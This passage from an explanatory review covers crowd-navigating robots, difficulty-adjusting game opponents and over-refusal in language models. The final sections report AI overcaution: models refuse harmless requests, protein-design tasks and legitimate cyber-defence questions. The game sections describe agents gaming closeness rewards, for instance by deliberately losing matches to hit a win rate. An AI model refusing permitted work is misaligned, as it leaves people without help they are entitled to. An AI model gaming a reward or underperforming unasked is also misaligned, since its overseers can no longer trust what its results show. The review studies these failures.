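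Joint prediction's advantage over separate prediction is smaller than it looks, because the planners faced different crowds. When the researchers grouped the runs by crowd density, the planner with separate predictions had 46% of its runs in the four densest groups, while the better joint planner had 19%. If the joint planner had faced the other planner's crowds and kept its own failure rate at each density, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe. On that estimate, joint prediction roughly halved the number of unsafe runs. In the densest crowds, where people stood almost shoulder to shoulder, both planners failed nearly every time, although the joint planner had only five runs there.

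The joint planners also made the robot's behavior easier to understand, an advantage the totals don't measure. When a robot using one was blocked, it turned on the spot, looking for a way through, and people could see that it was trying to go somewhere. The robot that stopped completely was harder to read because it might have been waiting or switched off.

### Denser crowds, in simulation

Most later tests have used simulated people, which may make robots look safer than they are. In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) report that one version of the joint method had no collisions in a simulator but was unsafe in 17% of runs among recorded paths of real pedestrians. They found the same 17% for SARL, a leading RL method that had no collisions in an earlier simulation study. They attribute the gap to simulated pedestrians giving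 way too easily, which makes an aggressive robot look safe. Recordings have the opposite bias, because a recorded pedestrian can't make room for a robot at all.

The same doubt applies to a test in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) trained a simulated robot among 11 to 16 pedestrians in a 3-by-3-meter area, then tested it with as many as 21, or 2.3 per square meter. With 21 pedestrians, the robot reached its goal in more than 99% of episodes, 86.4% without a collision and roughly 13% after hitting someone. At every density tested, it was nearly stationary less than 1% of the time.

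The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot reached its goal without a collision. ORCA, a standard method that calculates collision-free velocities from geometry, froze more often than the new method, even though it received the exact position and velocity of every pedestrian.

| Method | 11 people | 17 people | 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 96.2 | 94.0 | 86.4 |
| New method without the added reward | 95.8 | 92.6 | 79.6 |
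| New method without the cap on neighbors | 96.2 | 25.4 | 2.0 |
| ORCA | 95.2 | 87.8 | 74.8 |
| SARL | 47.0 | 28.0 | 9.8 |

The added reward is a shaping reward built from a potential that drops when the robot is near people. Zhang and colleagues reduce each person's effect as the number nearby increases. Otherwise, ten people nearby would count ten times as much as one, and the incentive to keep away from them could outweigh the reward for making progress.

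The cap matters far more. It limits how many pedestrians can appear in the list the robot receives, which is sorted by distance, much like GT Sophy's lists of cars. Without the cap, a larger crowd filled places in the list that had always been empty in training, and the robot's success collapsed. The reward was the same and the robot had more information about the crowd, but in a form it had never learned to use.

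A robot can also ask people to move. Nishimura and Yonetani (2020), in *L2B*, trained a simulated robot that could go around people or beep at them to clear a path. The robot earned the most reward for arriving quickly and was penalized for beeping at people nearby and, more heavily, for coming too close to them. Both penalties grew as the person got closer. They report more successful trips and fewer collisions than with SARL. Beeping gives the robot an alternative to pushing through or waiting, but here too the result depends on how the simulated people respond.

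### Hawks and doves

*Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves* (Reddi and Vinnicombe, 2025) studied two agents that had to learn to avoid each other from scratch, unlike the people in the cafeteria, who already knew how to share a room. Each agent started at one edge of a 64-by-64 grid and had to reach the opposite edge, and their paths met either head-on or at right angles. An agent received a reward for arriving, a small penalty for each moment it took, and a large penalty for colliding or leaving the grid on the wrong side.

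Both agents faced the same situation, but the effort of avoiding each other fell on one of them. It learned to step aside or wait, while the other learned to go straight to its goal. The agent that happened to find its reward first became the one that went straight.

Reddi and Vinnicombe explain this with a version of Hawks and Doves, a game from the study of animal conflict. Going straight while the other agent avoids you pays best, avoiding pays somewhat less, and a collision is much worse than either. They give only this order, so the numbers here are illustrative, with A's payoff first:

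| | B goes straight | B avoids |
|---|---|---|
| A goes straight | −100, −100 | 10, 8 |
| A avoids | 8, 10 | 8, 8 |

If both agents avoid, either can gain 2 by going straight instead, so mutual avoidance isn't stable. If both go straight, either can gain 108 by avoiding. When one goes straight and the other avoids, neither can do better by changing only its own behavior, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

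Mixing the two strategies at random doesn't produce a stable middle either. If B goes straight with probability p, A gets 10(1 − p) − 100p on average for going straight and 8 for avoiding. These are equal when p is 2/110, or about 1.8%, so two agents that both go straight at that rate have no reason to change. But learning turns a small accidental difference into fixed roles. If B starts to go straight slightly more often, A's best response is to avoid every time, and B's best response to that is to go straight every time.

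The roles also work only for this pair. Two agents that each learned to go straight in separate training runs would crash if they met.

The game has only two strategies, though, and a compromise can be stable when agents can yield partway. Suppose two robots, each half a meter wide, meet head-on, and each moves a quarter of a meter to its right. They just clear each other, and neither can move any less without a collision, so this symmetrical compromise is stable. It is also stable for one robot to move half a meter aside while the other keeps its course. A convention such as keeping to the right can settle which arrangement they use. Moderation is unstable when it is enough for one agent to yield, as when two paths cross and one agent has to go first.

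### Waymo becomes "confidently assertive"

City drivers face that situation at every four-way stop. For years, Waymo's driverless taxis waited at stop signs for everyone else and reliably let other drivers in, according to *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). One regular passenger in San Francisco avoided taking them downtown after sitting in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

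By late 2025 the cars were driving differently. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". Ludwick said this was necessary to expand the service in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. Ludwick gave the example of a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck. The law forbids both crossing a double yellow line and obstructing traffic. A human would go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too.

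That example is a better response to a particular situation, but some of the other behavior Bindley reports looks more like a general shift toward aggression. A pedestrian said a car began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front end. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo in September after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. Another Waymo changed lanes without signaling. One resident had heard from a friend that a car rolled through a stop sign, though Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully. That resident didn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo making a full stop on an empty street, but didn't entirely trust it to judge when rolling through would be safe.

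These anecdotes can't show how often the cars misbehave or whether they do it more than before. Waymo told Bindley that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver and had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers. If the company's comparison is fair, this is strong evidence about the cars' overall record, but much weaker evidence about the new driving style, because the total includes miles from the cautious years. Comparing crashes and near misses on similar streets before and after the change would be more informative.

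Waymo also hasn't explained how it made the cars more assertive, beyond saying that it updates their software regularly. It may have changed a penalty, improved the cars' predictions or added rules for cases like the delivery truck. GT Sophy's history suggests that these changes could have very different effects. Lowering a penalty makes an agent bolder even in dangerous situations, while better prediction can make it bolder only where that is safe.

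Reports from 2026 don't settle which of these happened. After the collision with a child in Santa Monica in January, federal regulators asked whether the car had been cautious enough near a school. In New York, reporters had been following several Waymo cars since the company began testing there in 2025. According to Streetsblog NYC's *Tuesday's Headlines* (2026), the cars didn't drive recklessly when driving themselves. Human drivers took over after the testing permits expired on April 1, and Streetsblog NYC thought the humans drove worse.

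## Game opponents that match the player

A game opponent overshoots when it is too strong for the person playing it. The Elo system, which rates chess players, shows how quickly a mismatch grows. If a player's rating is D points below the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Two equally rated players can each expect to score 0.5 points per game. A rating gap of 400 lowers the weaker player's expected score to 0.09, and a beginner rated 1,000 who faces a program rated 3,500 can expect about one point in 1.8 million games.

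An agent trained only to win keeps getting stronger, because extra strength never lowers its reward. The best level for the player is somewhere between too easy and too hard, and it shifts as the player improves or gets out of practice. Dynamic difficulty adjustment changes a game's difficulty during play to follow that shift.

### Competence and performance

In 2005, Andrade, Ramalho and colleagues, in *Challenge-Sensitive Action Selection*, split this into two problems. The agent needs competence, so it learns to play as well as possible. Then it needs to control its performance by using only as much of that skill as the player requires. (They call the two parts learning and adapting.)

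Their test was Knock'Em, a fighting game in which each fighter starts with 100 points of health. The agent learned to estimate the long-run reward of each of its 13 actions in each situation. At full strength, it always takes the action with the highest estimate. The adaptive version starts with the sixth-best action and checks the health scores about ten times per fight. If it is behind, it moves up one rank, and if it is ahead by 10 points or more, it moves down one. (The paper's worked example reverses these directions, which contradicts its own description of the method.)

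The table gives each agent's average lead in health at the end of 30 fights.

| Opponent | Full-strength agent | Adaptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted fighter | 52.5 | 0.4 |
| Random fighter | 55.5 | 4.5 |
| Full-strength agent | −2.2 | −7.3 |

The averages were close to even, but individual fights often weren't. The adaptive agent's margins had a standard deviation of 21 to 23 points. If the margins roughly followed a bell curve, at least a third of the fights ended with a margin of more than 20 points.

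Ranking actions also ignores how much better one is than the next. When an opponent takes your queen in chess, the best move may be to take theirs in return, and the second-best may lose the game. In a quiet position, the ten best moves may be almost equally good. An agent that always plays its fifth choice will therefore play well in quiet positions, then make an absurd mistake when only one move is good.

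### Making a strong player weaker

The simplest way to weaken an agent is to have it sometimes act at random. Andrade and colleagues rejected this because the random actions look wrong. Jumping backward, for example, makes sense under attack but looks very strange when nothing is happening.

Suppose one chess program plays 39 perfect moves and one terrible one, which lowers its chance of winning by 40 percentage points. Another program loses 1 point on each of its 40 moves. Both lose an average of 1 point per move. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) defines a blunder as a move that lowers the chance of winning by more than 10 points compared with the best move, so only the first program blunders, once per game.

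A novice could beat either program half the time. The first program makes one blunder and no mistakes in its other 39 moves, so a novice who doesn't notice the blunder loses badly. The second makes small mistakes throughout the game, as a human of about the novice's strength would.

Another option is to reduce how far ahead the program searches. This works poorly when the program evaluates positions well even without much search. In *Minibal* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026), a program that had learned to evaluate positions played a basic search program that hadn't. The first program won 99.64% of games with only a hundredth of a second per move, so there was almost no search time left to cut. A shallow search also makes different mistakes from a human beginner. It may catch every two-move trap but miss every five-move plan, whereas a beginner misses some of both.

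Fujita's *AlphaDDA* (2021) uses recent positions to estimate how well it is doing, then adjusts how many continuations its search simulates so that it plays worse when it is winning and better when it is losing. Other versions randomly disable parts of the agent's network or make it prefer worse moves. According to Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, adjusting the search worked best, but tuning it takes many games against opponents at the intended level.

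Developers can also save copies of an agent during training and use the early ones as easier opponents, as *Balancing the performance of a FightingICE agent* (2022) does in a fighting game. A half-trained agent is bad at whatever it hasn't learned yet, which may not be what a human beginner finds hard. For example, it might aim perfectly but be unable to defend.

A handicap changes the conditions of the game rather than the opponent's skill. A strong Go player may let a weaker one start with extra stones on the board. When GT Sophy came to *Gran Turismo 7* in 2023, players could choose a level and race several GT Sophy drivers in cars of differing performance. A separate one-on-one mode used identical cars to show how fast GT Sophy was. Handicaps can even out the results, but they change what the player practices. Someone who always starts a chess game a queen ahead gets little experience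 of equal positions.

Rubber-banding helps whichever side is behind, for example by speeding up the cars at the back of a race. It keeps the contest close but makes a lead worth less, so a player may do best to hang back until the end.

Zgonnikov and Mozgovoy (2026), in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment with Machine Learning for Air Hockey*, combine several of these methods. They aim for the "flow channel", the range between boredom and anxiety in which a player stays absorbed. Their reward doesn't mention this range. It gives the agent 4 points for scoring and takes away 8 for conceding, along with smaller terms for good positioning, so the agent learns to win. The balance comes from switching between three versions:

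| Version | Share of full training | Speed | Reaction delay | Random error in movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | all | 1 | none | none |
| Medium | two-thirds | 1 | none | 1 |
| Weak | one-third | 0.7 | 1 second | 2 |

The medium version plays while the scores are within three goals of each other. The weak version takes over when the computer leads by more than three, and the strong version when the player does.

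Zgonnikov and Mozgovoy report that the versions differ clearly in ability, but the switching rule can keep one side ahead by a steady margin. Suppose a player is better than the weak version and worse than the medium one. The player falls four goals behind, wins one back against the weak version, then loses it again to the medium one. From then on, the two sides score equally often, but the player stays three or four goals behind and loses the match. A player whose ability is between the medium and strong versions keeps winning by about the same margin.

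### Rewarding a close match

A designer can also put the close match into the reward. Noblega, Paes and Clua, in *Towards Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Game Balancing*, tried this in a fighting game in 2019. If L is the agent's lead in health, out of 100, and the largest acceptable lead is 30, the reward is

L/100 if L is below 0

L/30 if L is between 0 and 30

−(L − 30)/70 if L is above 30

This reward has an interior optimum, where the agent leads by exactly 30. That optimum is unhelpful because an agent that keeps this lead to the end wins every fight.

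Oliveira and Chaimowicz (2023), in *Investigating Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment*, changed the reward and added a penalty to control the win rate. The details are in Oliveira's thesis, *Aprendizado por reforço para ajuste dinâmico de dificuldade em jogos de luta* (2025). Let B be the agent's lead as a fraction of full health, negative if it is behind, and let c be the largest acceptable gap, here 0.15. The reward is

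1 − (B/c)² if the gap is at most c

−(|B| − c)/(1 − c) if it is larger

The reward is highest when the fighters are level. The agent receives a penalty of 1 whenever it is ahead if it has won more than 55% of its last 20 fights, and whenever it is behind if it has won less than 45% of them.

Oliveira compared this with the 2019 reward by training separate agents against a weak, a medium and a strong opponent. With the old reward, agents won about 75% of their recent fights against the medium and strong opponents and all of them against the weak one. With the new reward and penalty, all three agents ended up winning 45–55%. Agents could also learn other target win rates, such as 20–30% or 70–80%, but they learned slowly against the medium opponent, which tends to keep its distance.

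The old reward also let the agent keep collecting reward by running away once it had a suitable lead. Oliveira therefore gave the main reward only when someone's health changed, and a small penalty otherwise. Combat rose from 18% of the average match to 86%.

A target win rate does not guarantee close matches. *Simulation-Driven Balancing of Competitive Game Levels with Reinforcement Learning* (Rupp, Eberhardinger and Eckert, 2025) uses one to adjust maps instead of opponents. An agent swaps tiles on a small map, simulated players compete on it, and the agent's reward is how much closer the swap moved one player's win rate to the target. If the target is 50%, moving the win rate from 80% to 65% gives a reward of 0.15. But only wins count, so a map where each player wins half the matches by a huge margin scores as well as one with close matches.

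An opponent can exploit the same gap by crushing the player in one match and deliberately losing the next:

| | Wins by 80, then loses by 80 | Wins by 5, then loses by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 50% | 50% |
| Average lead | 0 | 0 |
| Oliveira's closeness reward at the final score | −0.76 | 0.89 |

The closeness reward can tell these agents apart because it scores each gap before averaging.

An agent could still remain within 15 points throughout by landing a few blows, then standing still until the player had hit back. Andrade and colleagues warned in 2005 that rewarding balance directly risked this behavior. Penalizing inactivity doesn't prevent it either, because health keeps changing. The reward would need another term for how the agent plays, such as a penalty for passing up obviously better actions or for doing things people rarely do.

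Matching unfamiliar opponents is harder still. Oliveira trained an agent against all three opponents and tested it against 24 programs, including those three. Its win rate fell within the 45–55% target against only three of the 24. Regularization, which discourages a network from memorizing its training examples, raised that number to seven at best. Against one program, a regularized agent had an average health gap of almost zero but won only 29% of its fights. Oliveira proposed training against a wider variety of opponents, produced by agents that learn by playing one another.

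*Personalized Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* (Fuchs, Gieseke and Dockhorn, 2024) trains one agent to imitate the individual player and another to beat the imitation. This tailors the opponent to that player, but the second agent is still trained to win. If it trains for too long, it may become unbeatable or exploit habits of the imitation that the player doesn't share.

Cohen-Solal and Cazenave avoid modeling the player at all. Their program searches like an ordinary game program but looks for the smallest winning advantage instead of the largest. If it can't find a winning move, it picks the one that loses by least. They tested it in seven board games, including chess, against programs with much weaker judgment:

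| What the program looks for | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest advantage | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Smallest winning advantage | 21% | 54% | 24% |
| Position closest to even | 1% | 30% | 69% |

The version that tried to balance the game by aiming for the most even position lost most of the time, usually by a narrow margin. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave suspect that it too often picks slightly losing positions, which give even weak opponents many chances to win.

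The version that looks for a small advantage can also pass up a certain win for a position it rates as barely winning, and then lose. To a person, this might look like losing on purpose. Making the program take every win it could prove moved its win rate from 3 percentage points below its loss rate to 10 above. It also overpowered very weak opponents, finishing 38 points ahead, compared with 100 for the ordinary program.

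### Learning from human games

Developers can train a program to play as people do instead of weakening a strong one. The chess program Maia learned from human games and has nine separate models for ratings from 1100 to 1900, according to *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025). Its successor, Maia-2, is a single model that takes the players' ratings as an input.

Researchers usually judge these models by move matching, the share of positions in which the model's top choice is the move the person played. *Otter* (2026) reports this share by rating group for Maia-2 and for its own model, which also uses earlier moves and the clock.

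| Players | Maia-2 | Otter |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled (up to 1600) | 51.72% | 54.66% |
| Advanced | 54.15% | 56.32% |
| Master | 53.87% | 57.09% |

The Maia-2 figures come from its published results, not a new test, so the gaps are approximate.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared how well several models predict human chess moves on the same 884,049 positions. Its new model, Maia-3, matched 57.1% of the moves. The best earlier model, Allie, matched 55.9%, while Maia-2 matched 52.0% and the original Maia 51.6%. *Matilda* (2026) describes Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves. *Matilda* also uses a similar network for Go. That network is part of the program KataGo and predicts moves for players of different strengths and eras.

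The 57% score should be judged against a maximum below 100%, because players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. A high score doesn't guarantee play at the right strength. Suppose 60% of players at some rating notice a certain kind of threat, and the others make various mistakes. A model that always plays the most common move will never miss it. Over ten such positions, a typical player makes about four mistakes and the model makes none, so the model plays better than the people it learned from.

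Always choosing the most likely move turns a 51% preference into a certainty. Choosing each move with its predicted probability restores the right number of mistakes on average. But if the model chooses each move separately, its moves may not follow a plan that one person would have.

*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) suggests that move matching is also poorly suited to judging style, because training Maia-2 further on the games of particular players raised its average accuracy by only 0.5%.

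Human-trained models can be combined with search to adjust their strength. AlphaZero-style programs decide which move to examine next by picking the one with the highest value of

Q + C · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's estimated value, P is the probability the network gives it, N is the number of times the search has visited the position, and n is the number of times it has tried the move. If the network was trained on human games, P estimates how likely a person is to play the move, and C sets how much weight that gets.

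Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times and tried each of two moves 24 times. The stronger move has a value of 0.6, but only 10% of people would play it. The other has a value of 0.5, and 60% would play it. Their scores are 0.6 + 0.04C and 0.5 + 0.24C, so the search tries the stronger move next if C is below 0.5 and the more popular one if C is above 0.5.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) found that, with suitable settings, adding search to a human-trained model in chess and Go made it both stronger and better at predicting human moves. One likely reason is that people also look ahead, so a model that only imitates their moves will miss some of what they foresee.

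### Does a weak player know less?

Jiao and colleagues tested whether Maia-2 lacks its expert knowledge when it plays as a beginner or has that knowledge but doesn't use it. They used more than a million positions where it blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones.

They first trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate on average, and accuracy on a typical concept varied by only about half a percentage point across ratings. The network represents a threat equally well whether or not the move it chooses responds to that threat.

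They then retrained only the last layer of the network, which turns its internal activity into moves, using a separate version for each concept. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. This shows that the network still contained the information needed for much better moves. It doesn't show where the model normally limits its play, because the retraining taught the last layer which moves to choose. The result resembles Andrade and colleagues' idea of high competence behind deliberately low performance, except that this model learned its weak play from people.

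Asking a language model to play a beginner relies on a similar separation, but the result is much harder to check. Chess has ratings and strong programs to judge each move, while most conversations have neither. In a research review, Jiao and colleagues report that how faithfully language models imitate a given level varies with the model and the scale used to measure it, and that simulated novices may keep an expert's reasoning. They cite a 2026 paper in which Yuan and colleagues argue that a believable student has to match a real student's knowledge as well as their way of talking. For example, a model playing a student who can't do trigonometry might set up the problem perfectly and then get the last line of arithmetic wrong. A trainee teacher would learn very little about such students from that mistake.

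Even in chess, predicting human moves is different from playing at a requested level. In the comparison by Monroe and colleagues, GPT-3.5, an old general-purpose language model, matched 53.7% of human moves, more than Maia-2 did. But GPT-3.5 had the earlier moves of each game as input, while Maia-2 didn't. The score also doesn't measure whether GPT-3.5 would make a beginner's mistakes when asked to.

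### Do players prefer it?

The evidence on whether people enjoy adaptive difficulty is mixed. Noblega and colleagues cite a later study by Andrade's group, which questioned people after they played a fighting game and found that satisfaction and balance were closely related. Zgonnikov and Mozgovoy list reports of greater satisfaction in *Tetris*, shooting games and memory training. But Vang concludes in *The Impact of Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment on Player Experience in Video Games* that adaptive difficulty can improve a player's experience or harm it.

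Oliveira cites a result from Vang in which three versions of a fighting-game agent won 51%, 46% and 41% of their fights against people, and players found the 46% version the most realistic and the most fun. This is weak evidence that people like an opponent they can just about beat, because other differences in how the agents fought probably mattered more than their win rates. By the Elo formula, neighboring versions differ by only about 35 rating points, and a player would need hundreds of fights to notice that from the results.

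Adaptation can also make a game slightly worse. In one Unity game, players reported a somewhat less positive experience afterward with a learned adaptive system than with fixed difficulty scaling, because the difficulty sometimes jumped sharply between levels. This is a problem with how the system adjusted, not necessarily with matching the player.

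## Refusing too much and complying too much in language models

A language model can overshoot in two directions when it decides whether to help. Over-refusal means declining a request that is in fact harmless, and over-compliance means carrying out one that the model should have declined. (Declining for lack of knowledge is a separate matter.) Each has its own rate:

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused / all harmless requests

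over-compliance rate = harmful requests carried out / all harmful requests

The denominators differ, so a developer who knows one rate can't work out the other.

Even if a model refuses only a small share of harmless requests, most of its refusals can still be mistakes, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, and a model refuses 95% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest. On average, it refuses 9.5 harmful requests and 49.5 harmless ones, so about five in six of its refusals are mistakes. It would have to refuse less than 1% of harmless requests for most of its refusals to be correct.

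Over-refusal rates from published tests can't be used directly in this calculation because the tests mostly use harmless prompts that look dangerous, and such prompts are much rarer in ordinary use.

### Moving the threshold or separating the requests

Suppose a model gives every request a danger score and refuses those that score above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful requests follow the same curve, shifted up by some gap.

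| Threshold | Harmless refused | Harmful carried out, gap of 2 | Harmful carried out, gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 15.9% |

Raising the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, while widening the gap can reduce both. The lowest equal error rates the developer can achieve are 15.9% each with a gap of 2 and 6.7% each with a gap of 3.

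If a test contains only harmless prompts, a model that has simply stopped refusing can be mistaken for one that has become better at telling harmless prompts from harmful ones. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, tested a method that removes the internal signal a model uses to refuse. Before the change, the small open model Qwen2.5-3B refused 26% of a set of harmless prompts and 68% of a set of harmful ones. Afterward, it refused almost none of either.

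Youden's J measures how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. It is the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused, so a perfect model scores 1 and a model that refuses at random scores 0, however often it refuses.

### Measuring both errors

XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, was the first test built specifically for over-refusal. It has 250 handwritten prompts that are harmless but resemble harmful ones, along with harmful prompts for contrast. One harmless prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which is a running computer program. Llama-2 refused, saying it could not help to harm any living being, "including a Python process".

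*OR-Bench* (2024) applied the same idea to 80,000 machine-written prompts. It found that, among 32 models, those with stronger safety training tended to refuse harmless prompts more often. We would expect this if developers had mostly been moving refusal thresholds.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, reached a different conclusion from an audit of 21 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They used four existing test sets, and another language model sorted each response into refusal, safe help or unsafe help. These are some of their results on OR-Bench prompts:

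| Model | Harmless refused | Harmful carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

The correlation between the two error rates was −0.03, and Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate carries essentially no information about how it handles harmful prompts. That conclusion is too strong, because the result depends heavily on Airavata, which did badly on both measures. Without Airavata, the correlation in their published OR-Bench figures is about −0.38, so among the other models, those that refused more harmless prompts did tend to carry out fewer harmful ones. The trade-off seems to be real but loose. Qwen-2.5-7B was close to the best on both measures, which a different refusal threshold alone would not explain.

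The two studies also measured safety differently. *OR-Bench* counted refusals of toxic prompts, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted a response as safe if it engaged with a toxic prompt without giving harmful help. A model that corrects a hateful premise instead of refusing the prompt passes their test.

Over-compliance is much harder to measure than over-refusal. When Al Hasan and Biswas had a second model judge the same responses, the over-refusal rates measured by the two judges correlated at 0.99, but the over-compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. The judges disagreed mostly about responses that gave some help along with a disclaimer.

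A single rate can also hide large differences between topics, and a model that is more cautious about a topic doesn't necessarily show better judgment about it. On a set of prompts about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those about Jewish people. It was also more likely than average to produce harmful content about Jewish people, though both that rate and the average were below 0.2%. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

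### Biologists and protein design

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tried to vary the danger of a request while keeping everything else the same. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each. In one task, the model had to plan a molecule that would bind to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin that US law controls. In May 2026, they gave each of the 141 prompts to each of 19 models five times.

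Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to 94.9%, with Kimi K2.6 refusing most often. A third of the prompts involved ordinary human proteins, so Kimi K2.6 must have refused at least about 85% of those, even if they were the only prompts it answered.

The researchers also wrote 15 prompts that any model should refuse, because each requested help making something more harmful with no legitimate purpose given. Kimi K2.6 refused these on all 75 attempts, but so did Grok 4.20, which ranked only seventh for refusals on the main test and had the highest J of any model, 0.787. Three other models, including Mistral Large 3, refused only one attempt in 75.

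J is calculated here from refusals of the most dangerous third of the main prompts, and those prompts kept a legitimate research purpose. A high J shows that a model responds differently to a human protein and a toxin, but not whether it should refuse a scientist working on the toxin.

Some refusals may not have come from the models themselves. The odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for models reached through Anthropic's service as for the others, and 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals cited its safety policy. On the 15 prompts that models should refuse, all of the service's refusals came from a content filter. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to the whole service, not specifically to the models' training. If a separate filter is blocking requests, retraining the model to refuse less would not prevent those refusals.

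The results also depend on the instructions that come before the prompt. When the researchers tried other instructions with five of the models on 36 of the prompts, the Anthropic models' refusal rates changed by at most 7 percentage points, while the other models' rates changed by 27 to 87 points.

More recent figures suggest that over-refusal isn't inevitable in biology. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the model Beam with 12 others on a test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. All 13 models responded appropriately to at least 97% of 144 harmless scientific prompts, but they did much worse on 398 high-risk prompts. Beam had the second-highest refusal rate, 64.6%, so most of the models failed to refuse more than a third. These prompts and models differ from those in RefusalBench, so the figures don't show that the models in the May study have improved.

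### Cyber defenders

People who defend computer networks have to ask about attacks. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, so every refusal was an error. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall: Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%.

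The models refused most often where defenders most needed help. They refused 43.8% of requests about securing systems against attack and 34.3% of those about analyzing malicious software, but none about reading logs. They also refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts.

Students who said they were authorized, for instance by mentioning that they were on the defending team, were refused more often than those who didn't (21.8% against 11.6%). These students may have been asking for riskier things, so Campbell and colleagues rewrote the refused prompts to remove the claim. The refusal rate on the same tasks dropped from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the claim itself seems to have caused much of the gap. The study's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both a claim of authorization and attack vocabulary, is much weaker evidence,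 because the published rates imply that it comes from only about ten prompts.

It can be rational for a model to become more suspicious when someone claims to be authorized, since attackers can make the same claim. If 1% of people asking about an exploit are attackers, and attackers claim authorization three times as often as defenders do, the claim raises the chance that the person is an attacker to about 3%. That chance is still small, and whether it justifies a refusal depends on what the answer would let an attacker do.

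### Why refusal spreads

Safety training usually shows a model harmful requests paired with refusals. Suppose a simple model decides whether to refuse by adding the weights for two features of a request: a violent word and a human target. Both weights start at 0. Training the model to refuse a request adds 1 to the weight of each feature in that request, and training it to answer a request subtracts 1 from each.

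| Request | Violent word | Person as target | Score after learning to refuse the first request | Score after also learning to answer the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill my neighbor? | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| How do I kill a Python process? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| How do I boil an egg? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody taught this model to refuse the question about the Python process. Its score rose because it shares a feature with the harmful request.

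Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe the same effect in real networks. If a model trains on a response to prompt x, the change in the probability of that response to another prompt x′ is roughly proportional to

K(x′, x)

This quantity measures how much the adjustments that change the model's output for x also change its output for x′. In the toy model, K is the number of features the two requests share.

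In one study, researchers trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary requests with answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. Two of the models responded safely to more than 90% of harmful test prompts, but all three refused over 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. K was high between the harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes from the start, and training barely changed it. One model's probability of refusing even an ordinary question about hurricanes rose to about 10% for part of training.

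The shared features can sound harmless. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for help creating a fake testimonial video. A model that learns to refuse it may also become more likely to refuse requests that contain "can you help me" or "create a video". The researchers call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

To test whether refusal spreads to similar requests, researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harm and keep everything else. They then made these harmless versions progressively less like the originals. A model with little previous safety training refused 3.6% of the closest versions. After training that combined refusals of harmful requests with answers to ordinary ones, it refused 71% of the closest versions and 45% of the most distant. Refusals declined steadily with distance, as one would expect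 if refusal spreads by similarity.

Neither account fully explains why the problem persists when the training data includes harmless look-alikes with correct answers. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, looked at the gradients, the adjustments that each training example makes to the network. Those from harmful requests point in similar directions, so they add up to a strong pull. Those from harmless look-alikes are more scattered. For a look-alike x, define the model's preference for refusing as

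m = ln P(refusal | x) − ln P(helpful answer | x)

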